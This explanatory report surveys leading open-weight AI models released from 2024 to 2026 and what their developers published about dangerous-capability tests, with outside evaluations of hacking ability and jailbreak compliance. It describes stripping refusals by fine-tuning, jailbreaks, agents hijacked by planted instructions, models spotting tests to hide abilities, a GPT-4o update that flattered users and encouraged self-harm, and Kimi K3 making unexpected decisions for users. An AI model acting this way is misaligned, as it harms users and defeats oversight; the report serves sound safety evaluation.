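# Open-weight AI models released without published dangerous-capability tests

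## What is an open-weight model, and what counts as a dangerous-capability test?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its trained parameters, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, estimated that the best open-weight models trail the strongest closed ones by less than a year. Developers released several of the most capable open-weight models, from DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 to GLM-5.2 in June 2026, without publishing tests of whether the models could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological or chemical weapon, or whether they could escape human control.

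### What a developer gives up

A model's weights are the numbers, a trillion or more in the largest models, that determine how it turns an input into an output. During training, a computer adjusts them until the model predicts its training text well, and further training teaches it to follow instructions and decline some requests. The weights are stored in files, and anyone with the files and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's servers, permission or knowledge. DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind R1, publishes all its weights under the MIT License, which lets users download and deploy them freely.

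People often call open-weight models open source, though most are not. Bengio and colleagues describe a range of access, from models no outsider can use, to hosted models that users reach only through servers controlled by the developer or another provider, to releases that include the training data and code. Most downloadable models include only the weights.

Having a model's weights is enough to fine-tune it, which means training it further on a relatively small set of examples to change what it does. A hospital can adapt a model to take medical notes on its own machines, without sending patient data to anyone, and a language community can adapt one to a language that large companies neglect. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests or add skill in a harmful field. Because fine-tuning the largest models takes a lot of hardware and expertise, Tse, Galeev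 and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, expect misuse of those models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. But they note that one capable group can strip the safeguards and republish the model, after which ordinary users need only download it. The framework is joint work by Concordia AI, a social enterprise for AI safety, and Z.AI, the maker of GLM.

A company that hosts a model can monitor usage, limit the rate of requests, detect unusual activity, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). Once it publishes the weights, it loses all of these controls over downloaded copies. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o,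 a hosted model, then restored the old version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, the downloadable model it published that August, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. If someone finds a flaw in it, the company can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone switch.

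Withdrawing an open-weight model fails for the same reason. After Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, was released, people discovered that it could produce child sexual abuse material. Its distributors eventually withdrew it, but copies still circulate, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*. Bengio and colleagues judge that removing a model from the big hosting sites hinders casual misusers, but a motivated person can find a copy elsewhere. A developer can therefore release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot undo the release. Companies that favour openness accept this too. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), which followed the company's release of two open-weight models, describes release as irreversible.

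### Safeguards in the weights and around them

Developers train model-level safeguards into the weights, mainly by teaching the model to refuse harmful requests. System-level safeguards operate around the model and include input and output filters, monitoring, and account bans. Hosts of the strongest closed models rely on both kinds, but a download of the weights includes only the model-level safeguards. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, though Casper and colleagues note that anyone running the model can trivially switch it off.

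Refusal training remains in a model when someone downloads its weights, but it is fragile. Tse and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples removed it, and other work in which fine-tuning on harmless data accidentally weakened it. According to Casper and colleagues, people have fine-tuned thousands of text models specifically to disable safeguards. Researchers hope that data filtering, which removes dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it, will be harder to undo. They are also working on tamper resistance, the degree to which a safeguard survives further training or other changes to the weights.

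Safeguards on hosted models can also be bypassed, either with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals, or through fine-tuning where the host offers it. Many models are also available both hosted and as downloadable weights, as DeepSeek's are. A test run through DeepSeek's website, with the company's own controls in place, is weak evidence of what someone who downloads the weights would encounter. A guardrail-free test, which is a dangerous-capability test run without system-level safeguards, is meant to address this. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), DeepSeek's risk framework of December 2026 requires one for any model the company is considering for open release.

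### Capability and refusal

A dangerous-capability test measures what a model can do in a domain where it could cause severe harm. Developers choose somewhat different domains. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compares twelve companies' safety policies. The most common concerns were biological weapons, cyberattack and the automation of AI research. Some policies also cover autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself across servers and earns the money to keep running.

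A refusal test measures how often a model declines harmful requests, while a dangerous-capability test measures how well it could carry them out. Suppose, hypothetically, that a new model declines all 1,000 test requests for help with breaking into computer networks, but could break into a well-defended network from start to finish. Its refusal score is perfect. A week after the weights are released, someone fine-tunes the refusals away. The model keeps its hacking skill, and the score now describes a version that no attacker would bother to use. Conversely, a model that answers every harmful request, but answers badly, fails the refusal test and adds little danger.

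Refusals can also distort a capability test, because a question the model declines looks like one it could not answer. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, therefore calls for testing a version of the model that almost never refuses. If the company plans to release the weights, the framework also calls for fine-tuning the model before the test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces the passage containing both requirements.

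### The main types of test

Question sets are the cheapest tests to run. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes two of the best known in biology. LAB-Bench has more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions on reading the literature, interpreting figures and manipulating DNA sequences. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions, written by PhD-level virologists to test practical laboratory know-how. Testers can repeat these sets quickly and use them to compare models, but a good score shows knowledge, which may not translate into practical ability. In *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025), Amazon found that its model's theoretical knowledge of cybersecurity had improved, but the risk of the model carrying out practical attack exercises had not changed.

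Agent tasks test whether a model can carry out work such as a cyberattack. An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a command line, that works through many steps without a person directing each one. In the simpler tasks, known as capture-the-flag exercises, the agent must exploit a weakness in a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. The harder ones take place in a simulated network. For *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) built a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to take over and a simulated industrial control system that takes 7. With the same computing budget, the average number of steps completed in the corporate network rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o (August 2024) to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The best single run reached step 22, which covers about six of the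 14 hours of work a human expert would need for the whole attack. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, has since completed both scenarios from end to end. The testers still design the simulated network, but succeeding in it is much closer to carrying out a real attack than answering a question correctly is.

Human uplift trials measure how much AI models help people perform a task. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to work with or without the models, give both groups the same tasks, and attribute the difference in results to the models. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on five practical tasks in a real laboratory. One group had only the internet, and the other also had the leading models of the time with their safety classifiers off. Access to the models made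 no significant difference to whether participants completed the core set of tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), by contrast, novices answered questions and wrote code instead of handling samples, and those with AI help were about four times as accurate as those with only a web search, by Zhang's account. Both results are probably sound, since novices lack both knowledge, which a model can supply, and manual skill, which it supplies less readily. Both trials used models from 2025, so neither sets a limit on what later models can add. These trials are slow and expensive, and Zhang warns that their results vary with the choice of participants, the time allowed and the tasks. The same caution applies to expert red-teaming, in which specialists play the attacker and judge how useful the model's help is.

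### Why a low score proves little

Elicitation is the work of drawing out a model's full ability in a test, and poor elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is. The simplest mistake is to stop the model too early. Language models read and write in tokens, short pieces of text, and testers usually cap how many a model may use on a task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) raised these caps to between ten and a thousand times their usual level. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, the cap rose from about 64,000 tokens to 5 million. Scores rose substantially there and on tests of cybersecurity, mathematics and command-line work, and much less on some others. Newer models gained more from the higher caps, so a test with a small fixed cap misses more of a model's ability with each generation. In the UK institute's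 simulated attacks, a tenfold increase in tokens improved results by up to 59%. The gains did not level off, and they required no special skill from the person running the model.

Test results also depend on the software around the model, called the scaffold, which supplies tools, keeps notes and controls retries. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) finds that published scores mix up what a model can do with "what the scaffold lets it do". Bengio and colleagues report that models have also become better at telling a test from real use, which can hide abilities regardless of the testing budget. OpenAI's framework therefore treats any single measurement as a lower bound, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a joint agenda for safety research, concludes that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability.

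This matters more for open-weight releases. When someone finds a better scaffold for a hosted model, the host can test again and tighten its filters. Once the weights are published, every later improvement in elicitation applies to a model the developer can no longer change. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to judge a model by what a well-resourced downloader could get it to do. Some developers have tried to measure this directly. For *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, OpenAI researchers fine-tuned a model to be as harmful as they could make it, then tested it.

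### Four states of disclosure

Most downloadable models are too weak for dangerous-capability tests to matter. The tests matter for frontier open-weight models, meaning those that match or come close to the best downloadable model at the time of release. This definition compares a model only with other downloadable models, whereas the usual one compares it with the most advanced AI of any kind. The narrower comparison suits open weights because earlier downloads stay in circulation, and a new release adds risk only through the harm it makes possible beyond what existing models and tools already allow. Similarly, DeepSeek's framework allows the release of a model weaker than the strongest open-weight reference, but requires further analysis, mitigation and approval for one that matches or exceeds it.

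What developers of such models publish about dangerous capabilities falls into four states.

| State at release | What the developer has published | What an outsider can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing published | No mention of dangerous-capability tests, or only general warnings | Nothing about the model's abilities |
| Testing claimed without results | A statement that tests took place or that the risk was acceptable, without scores | The developer's own verdict, which nobody can check |
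| Refusal results only | Rates at which the model declines harmful requests or resists jailbreaks | How the unmodified model behaves |
| Capability results published | Scores in at least one domain of severe harm, with some account of the method | A lower bound on ability in the domains tested |

A model's state can differ by domain, for example if its developer publishes scores for cyberattack but nothing on biology. A model can also have a safety section that contains no test results. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Nearly all had a model card, the document that describes a model to its users, and 75.2% had fields on safety. Many of those fields held only broad disclaimers, such as that the model may generate harmful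 content, and included no test protocol or observed failures. A card like that belongs in the top row of the table. Even full results can be hard to compare across developers, because much of the existing testing is specific to one company or covers a single capability, according to *FUSE* (2026).

A developer may have tested a model for dangerous capabilities and kept the results private. There can be decent reasons for this. Zhang notes that secrecy about methods may keep hazardous information out of circulation. But secrecy also stops outsiders from checking the quality of the tests. "Released without published tests" therefore describes only the public record, not what the developer knew when it released the weights.

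## Which leading open-weight models came out without published tests?

Of eight leading open-weight models released between July 2024 and July 2026, only the oldest, Meta's Llama 3.1, clearly came with results from dangerous-capability tests. Four came with no information about such tests, as far as the public record shows: DeepSeek-R1, Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Meta claimed to have tested Llama 4 but gave no scores, and Moonshot AI published only refusal results for Kimi K2. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is harder to classify because a score for its hacking ability appeared after the launch, and it is unclear where that score came from.

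### Llama 3.1 and the first DeepSeek-R1 paper

Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024. Its largest version, with 405 billion parameters, was among the strongest models anyone could then download. The accompanying paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, describes two human uplift trials. In the cyberattack trial, 62 Meta volunteers, some security specialists and some novices, attempted hacking exercises with ordinary internet access and then with the model as well. In the chemical and biological trial, pairs of participants spent six hours planning a fictitious attack, some with only the internet and others with the model too, and specialists assessed the plans. Meta found no significant benefit from the model in either trial.

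Llama 3.1 belongs among the models with published capability results. Meta reported who took part in its two trials, what they had to do and what it compared, so readers could dispute its conclusion. However, a trial of 62 people can miss a modest effect, and neither trial showed what the model could do after someone had fine-tuned it for harm.

DeepSeek released the weights of R1 in January 2025, along with a paper on how it had trained the model to reason through problems. DeepSeek reported that R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on mathematics, coding and reasoning. OpenAI had already published dangerous-capability tests for o1 and rated it a medium risk for chemical and biological weapons.

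DeepSeek released R1 without published safety test results. The January paper had no safety evaluation and mentioned safety only in passing. DeepSeek wrote that the last stage of training rewarded harmless answers as well as helpful ones, and it blamed safety training for R1's weak score on a Chinese factual quiz, where the model declined some of the questions.

### Llama 4, Qwen3 and Kimi K2

Meta disclosed less about Llama 4, which it released in April 2025. It wrote in the model card that it had used expert-designed evaluations to check whether the model could help someone plan or carry out a chemical or biological attack, and had built challenges to test whether it could automate cyberattacks or exploit security flaws. Meta concluded that Llama 4 did not plausibly enable catastrophic cyber outcomes. The card contained no scores, no task descriptions, and no conclusion about chemical and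 biological weapons. Llama 4 is the clearest case of a developer claiming to have tested a model without publishing the results. Meta had published its trial designs nine months earlier.

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen et al., 2025), from the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, similarly notes that Meta reported evaluating chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats but did not report the methods or results. As far as the researchers knew, Meta had also not tried to remove the model's safeguards before running these evaluations. Their criticism fits Llama 4 well but is too harsh for Llama 3.1. Meta described how it ran the Llama 3.1 trials and what it found, though it did not test a version with the safeguards removed.

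Alibaba released Qwen3 in late April 2025. Dombrowski and colleagues found a brief safety evaluation for an earlier generation, Qwen-2.5, which showed that the model seldom complied with requests about crime, fraud, pornography and privacy. The Qwen3 technical report covered architecture, training and ordinary benchmarks, but included no refusal rates or tests for severe harm. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but Chae and colleagues found that neither the model cards nor the licences mentioned it.

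Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2 in July 2025 and a technical report later that month. The main results in *Kimi K2* (2025) compare the model with GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Opus and other leading systems on coding, mathematics and science. For the report's safety evaluation, Moonshot used Promptfoo, an open-source tool that generates hostile prompts, to attack K2 with requests involving harmful content, crime, misinformation, privacy and security. It reported how often K2 resisted, next to the figures for DeepSeek and Qwen models.

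Moonshot published more safety results for K2 than DeepSeek or Alibaba had for their models that year, and the comparison with rival models made the figures easier to interpret. But Moonshot had measured whether K2 would refuse harmful requests, so K2 belongs among the models with refusal results only.

### What changed when *Nature* published the R1 paper

*Nature* published a revised version of the R1 paper in September 2025, almost eight months after the weights came out. DeepSeek had added detail, including on safety, in response to reviewers' comments. The new version acknowledged that people could jailbreak R1 into giving relatively detailed harmful answers, and its supplementary material included a full safety report.

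For that report, DeepSeek tested R1 on public safety benchmarks and on its own questions about discrimination, illegal acts, harmful behaviour and ethics. It repeated the tests in many languages and under jailbreak attacks. It rated R1's built-in safety as moderate, comparable to the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and rated the model's safety as superior with what DeepSeek calls its risk control system switched on. This system-level safeguard screens conversations for risky keywords and then has another model review them.

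Reporting results with and without the risk control system was useful, because the results without it are closer to what people who download the model would encounter. But both sets of results measure refusals, and a refusal score can reveal little about severe harm. On the public benchmark HarmBench, for example, DeepSeek attributed R1's weak result mainly to questions involving intellectual property, such as requests for song lyrics. A model can lose points both for reproducing lyrics and for explaining a weapon, and the total score doesn't show which it did.

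The *Nature* version was therefore the first to include safety results for R1, and these covered only refusals. It did not test how much R1 could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, or whether the model could copy itself or evade control. When this version was published, people had been downloading and modifying R1 since January.

### Did DeepSeek test in private?

According to Chang and Hsiao, in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, the *South China Morning Post* reported in 2025 that DeepSeek had completed an undisclosed evaluation of frontier risks, the severe dangers that the most advanced models might pose. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, and DeepSeek did not respond to requests for comment.

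A more detailed retelling, by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, attributes the story to one person familiar with the matter and describes dangerous-capability tests of self-replication and offensive hacking. DeepSeek had not disclosed the findings, the dates or the models involved. Both accounts retell the same newspaper story, so they count as one source, and neither gives readers a way to check it.

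The report is plausible. DeepSeek had the staff and computing power to run such tests, and Chang and Hsiao suggest a motive for silence, writing that Beijing's cautious approach leads companies to keep information about AI risks confidential. But the evidence is weak. It supports only the claim that someone told a newspaper that DeepSeek had tested, and it cannot establish that DeepSeek tested R1, that it did so before releasing the weights, or that the tests were any good. R1 still belongs among the models released without published tests, because DeepSeek itself had made no public claim to have tested.

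Chinese institutions also hold results that outsiders cannot use. In July 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, released safety and security evaluations of 15 models: two from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba's Qwen series and four from Zhipu (now Z.ai). It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Most of the reported results were anonymous, so readers usually could not tell how a particular Qwen or GLM model was rated.

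### DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on 24 April 2026. The technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), runs to more than 50 pages and has no safety section. DeepSeek described V4 Pro as the new state of the art among open models and estimated from its reasoning benchmarks that it was about three to six months behind the best closed models.

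The company had tested the model extensively in other areas. It used 114 programming contest problems to estimate that V4 Pro would rank 23rd among human competitors on the contest site Codeforces. It had people blindly compare the model's work with that of Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 professional tasks in Chinese, from 13 industries. It also asked 85 of its own developers and researchers whether they would make V4 Pro their main coding model, and 52% said yes.

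Many of the coding tests ran V4 Pro as an agent with a command line and a file editor, for up to 500 steps. Agent tests of hacking need much the same equipment, so a lack of means probably doesn't explain their absence from the report. In its list of limitations, DeepSeek wrote that the model's design had become complex and that it did not fully understand some of the techniques that kept training stable, but it did not discuss misuse.

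A separate model card from DeepSeek (2026) covers architecture, licence, intended use and training data, but has no section on testing. The only filtering it describes removes personal and sensitive information, such as credit card numbers, and it doesn't mention removing material on weapons or hacking. According to the card, people who use V4 through DeepSeek's servers must accept the company's terms of service, while people who download it receive the MIT License.

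DeepSeek released an official version of V4 Pro on 13 August 2026, and this time it published a result from a hacking test. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* (2026), a page for developers who use the model through NVIDIA, republishes the scores on ten benchmarks, including CyberGym, in which an agent must reproduce known security flaws in real software. The new version scored 83.3 on CyberGym, and the April preview scored 52.7 in the same comparison. The original technical report did not include the preview's score.

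DeepSeek reported scores of 83.1 for Anthropic's Fable 5 and 78.3 for Opus 4.8 on the same test. The comparison probably favors DeepSeek somewhat, because the Fable 5 score comes from a setup that passes some refused requests to another model. Even so, DeepSeek was advertising a downloadable model as equal to a leading hosted one at a skill attackers would want.

The August release counts as having published capability results for cyberattack under this report's definitions, because the score comes with some description of the settings. DeepSeek presented the score as a measure of performance, alongside software engineering and tool use. It published the score without assessing what a downloader might do with the ability, and without any results for biological weapons, chemical weapons or loss of control. NVIDIA's page leaves users responsible for adding guardrails before they deploy the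 model.

### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. The best evidence of what it disclosed is *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that evaluates AI models. The assessment presents CAISI's results alongside Z.ai's in each area it examined. On general ability, Z.ai called GLM-5.2 the strongest open-source model on standard coding benchmarks and placed it roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

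In three other areas, CAISI recorded that Z.ai had reported no benchmark results at all:

- cyber capabilities, meaning how well the model can find and exploit weaknesses;
- agent security, meaning whether attackers can hijack the model with instructions hidden in emails or documents;
- safeguards, meaning whether the model declines harmful requests.

The first of these would have been a dangerous-capability test and the last a refusal test, so GLM-5.2 had neither. CAISI did not assess biological capability, so its comparison does not show whether Z.ai had published anything on it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Z.ai published no safety framework for the model and did not answer questions from the technology news site TechCrunch.

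The missing cyber results mattered most, because CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model when it came out. Z.ai helped write the risk management framework by Tse and colleagues that year, so it either already knew how to approach the problem or learned then.

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. The launch post by Kimi (2026), Moonshot's consumer brand, has a 35-row benchmark table that covers coding, office work, reasoning and vision, but not hacking, biology or resistance to misuse. The post's one warning related to control is that K3 can be too proactive and may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf. Moonshot advised users to set explicit limits but did not report how often K3 behaves this way.

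The same table includes PostTrain Bench, which tests whether an agent can improve another AI model through further training. This is a form of automated AI research, one of the concerns that METR found most often in company safety policies. K3 scored 36.6, against 41.4 for Fable 5 and 34.1 for Opus 4.8. Moonshot also reported that an early version of K3 had done most of its team's work on optimising kernels, the small programs that run on AI chips. Both results give some information about the risk from automated AI research, though Moonshot presented them as coding achievements rather than as evidence about risk.

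It is less clear whether Moonshot published a hacking test for K3. DeepSeek's August comparison gives K3 a CyberGym score of 80.0 but doesn't make clear whether Moonshot or DeepSeek ran the test. Moonshot published a technical report along with the weights, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). *Kimi K3*, a set of third-party notes on Hugging Face, lists a cyber-capability evaluation among the model's results, separately from those of independent benchmarking firms. This evaluation may come from Moonshot's report or from a government assessment, so the notes are not enough to credit Moonshot with publishing a dangerous-capability test.

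Unlike the other models here, K3 had a government test published before its weights came out. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) assessed its cyber capabilities between the announcement and the open release, and TechInformed confirms that the weights followed. Moonshot's launch post contained no test of K3's hacking ability, but downloaders could read the government test before they had the model. Releasing a model on a company's own servers first, even for eleven days, gives outsiders a chance to test it and publish the results before the weights are out. None of the developers of the earlier models in this record used such a gap to publish tests of their own.

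### Does the 2025 finding about disclosure still hold?

Dombrowski and colleagues surveyed disclosures by Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek in July 2025. They concluded that public information did not suggest that leading open-weight developers were running rigorous safety evaluations. Where developers did run evaluations, they appeared to test only the finished model with its safeguards in place.

OpenAI became an exception within weeks, with its worst-case tests of gpt-oss. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel wrote in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that DeepSeek and Alibaba soon released models of similar capability without comparable evaluations. They acknowledged that both companies might have judged their models safe, but noted that the public had no way to check.

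The finding held for the main Chinese releases in the first half of 2026. DeepSeek published no safety results with the V4 preview, and Z.ai published none on hacking or safeguards with GLM-5.2. The finding also holds for K3's launch post, but it is uncertain whether it holds for the technical report. The main change is that DeepSeek published CyberGym scores, which measure hacking ability. Developers now compete on that ability and therefore publish results for it. The scores give outsiders a measure they did not have in 2025, but they do not address the researchers' main complaint, which was that developers did not test what a model would do once someone had removed its safeguards.

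Refusal testing has become more thorough. A good example is *K2-Horizon*, a November 2026 report from the Institute of Foundation Models on a family of open models unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2. The developers gave each model 88 safety tasks in English and had a GPT-5.6 model grade 16,458 answers per model. They also ran their model as an agent on 311 tasks in simulated browsers, coding environments and file systems. Some of these tasks contained openly malicious requests, some contained hidden instructions meant to hijack the agent, and others were harmless and checked whether it remained useful. The developers compared the results with those of DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3, and in the agent tests with GLM-5.2 as well.

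This is far more than Moonshot did for Kimi K2 a year earlier, and the agent tasks address a real danger for people who deploy these models. But none of them is a dangerous-capability test, so even a model with a long safety section can lack published tests of this kind.

Chae and colleagues also searched the cards of their 500 models for safety terms. They found terms related to information security in the documentation of 288 models, and terms related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear hazards in 256. Many cards contain only disclaimers, so these counts are upper limits on disclosure. The amount of documentation was almost unrelated to a model's popularity and much more closely related to its developer. Cards for Meta and Google models tended to use more safety terms, and cards for Alibaba's Qwen models tended to use few.

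### The record, release by release

| Model | Weights released | Developer | What the developer published | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | Meta | **Capability results:** human uplift trials on hacking and on chemical and biological attack planning | Tests after harmful fine-tuning |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | DeepSeek | **Nothing** at release; refusal and jailbreak results in *Nature* in September 2025 | Capability tests in any domain of severe harm |
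| Llama 4 | April 2025 | Meta | **Testing claimed without results**, with a verdict on cyberattack only | Scores and task descriptions |
| Qwen3 | April 2025 | Alibaba | **Nothing** | Refusal results and capability tests |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | Moonshot AI | **Refusal results only**, in a report later that month | Capability tests in any domain of severe harm |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, preview | April 2026 | DeepSeek | **Nothing** at release; a CyberGym score appeared in the August comparison | Refusal results and capability tests |
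| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Z.ai | **Nothing** on cyber capability, agent security or safeguards | Results in those three areas, and a safety framework for the model |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Moonshot AI | **Nothing** on hacking, biology or safeguards in the launch post; a CyberGym score of uncertain origin by August | Results in those areas at launch |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, official version | August 2026 | DeepSeek | **Capability results** for hacking only, presented as a performance score | Biology, chemistry, loss of control, and any assessment of risk |

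## What did outside testers find after release?

Outside testers found that the leading Chinese open-weight models became much better at hacking between early 2025 and late 2026, and that their safeguards did little to stop them from helping users hack. The 2025 models complied with most harmful requests once jailbroken, but they were mediocre at hacking. By July 2026, Kimi K3 could occasionally take over a simulated corporate network on its own. Testers have published far less about biological and chemical weapons, and most of that work measures refusals.

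### DeepSeek's models in 2025

The first results came 11 days after DeepSeek released R1. Researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania applied an automated jailbreak to 50 random prompts from the HarmBench benchmark, and R1 complied with all of them. The same attack succeeded on 26% of prompts against OpenAI's o1-preview, a competing reasoning model, and on 96% against the largest version of Llama 3.1, the best-known American open-weight model.

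A few days later Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said on the podcast *ChinaTalk* that DeepSeek's model had done worse than any other Anthropic had tested for bioweapons risk. The test checked whether a model would produce dangerous information that is hard to find with a search engine or in a textbook, and Amodei said DeepSeek's model had no blocks against doing so. He did not think DeepSeek's models were literally dangerous yet, but said later ones might be. His remark is weak evidence, like Meta's statement about Llama 4, because Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, did not say which DeepSeek model it had tested, and published no questions or scores.

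CAISI published a much fuller evaluation on 30 September 2025, covering R1, its May 2025 update R1-0528, and V3.1 from that August. CAISI found that agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than the leading US models to follow malicious instructions planted in their data. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models.

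The hacking scores were less alarming. CAISI listed them again in December 2025, when it evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, a newer model from Moonshot. Cybench is a set of capture-the-flag exercises, and CVE-Bench tests whether an agent can exploit known flaws in web applications. The figures are percentages of tasks solved.

| Model | Released | Cybench | CVE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 16.7 | 26.7 |
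| DeepSeek R1-0528 | May 2025 | 35.5 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | August 2025 | 40.0 | 36.7 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 40.0 | 50.5 |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI, open-weight) | August 2025 | 49.5 | 42.2 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI, hosted) | August 2025 | 73.5 | 65.6 |

The original R1 solved about one in six Cybench tasks. Its score more than doubled with the May update, but gpt-oss would still have been more useful to an attacker than any model DeepSeek released that year. Kimi K2 Thinking overtook gpt-oss on CVE-Bench, though CAISI considered it only a modest improvement on V3.1 overall. The early warnings about R1 were therefore right about its safeguards, but they gave little information about how much harm it could help someone do.

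### How well GLM-5.2 could hack

For its assessment of GLM-5.2, completed in July 2026, CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers instead of using Z.ai's service. It used a compressed version of the model because Z.ai appeared to serve the same version to its users. To check that compression and setup had not weakened the model, CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's published benchmark scores. In the capability tests, it ran the US models without their system-level safeguards so that filters would not lower their scores.

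The main hacking test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It uses 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each one, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, then must build the most powerful exploit it can. A model earns credit for up to 16 achievements, ranging from making the program crash to running any code the attacker chooses. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the available credit, compared with 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 38.1% for Opus 4.8.

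The test gives credit for partial progress, so these figures do not mean that GLM-5.2 broke into the browser engine in a fifth of its attempts. The test also starts from flaws that someone has already found and fixed. Exploiting these is easier than finding new flaws, but it is still useful to an attacker because many people are slow to install updates. On a second test, a selection of difficult capture-the-flag challenges, GLM-5.2 solved 39.3%, compared with 65.6% for Mythos Preview and 70.5% for GPT-5.5.

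CAISI estimated that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. To combine results from different tests, CAISI used item response theory, a method first developed to score school exams. Each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ. The method assumes that a model solves a task with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. On CAISI's scale, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten, so if one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points stronger would solve it about 91% of the time.

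UK AISI came to much the same view with different tests in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. It tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. The easiest tasks needed a technical background but little knowledge of security, and the hardest needed more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex at every level of difficulty. V4 Pro performed about as well as Opus 4.5, from November 2025.

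GLM-5.2 did less well in long attacks. On the institute's simulated corporate network, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of 32, then stalled. The institute could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. If planning was the problem, a better scaffold might get it further.

The open-weight models also cost less to run. At list prices, one full attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. On tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. The institute used other hosting companies, so its actual costs may have differed. Low prices matter because an attacker can run an unreliable model many times and needs only one success.

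### What GLM-5.2 refused

CAISI tested GLM-5.2's willingness to help with hacking by writing 30 requests with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, on topics such as sabotage and evading security software. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But when CAISI gave the model ten ExploitBench tasks, it worked on all of them without refusing.

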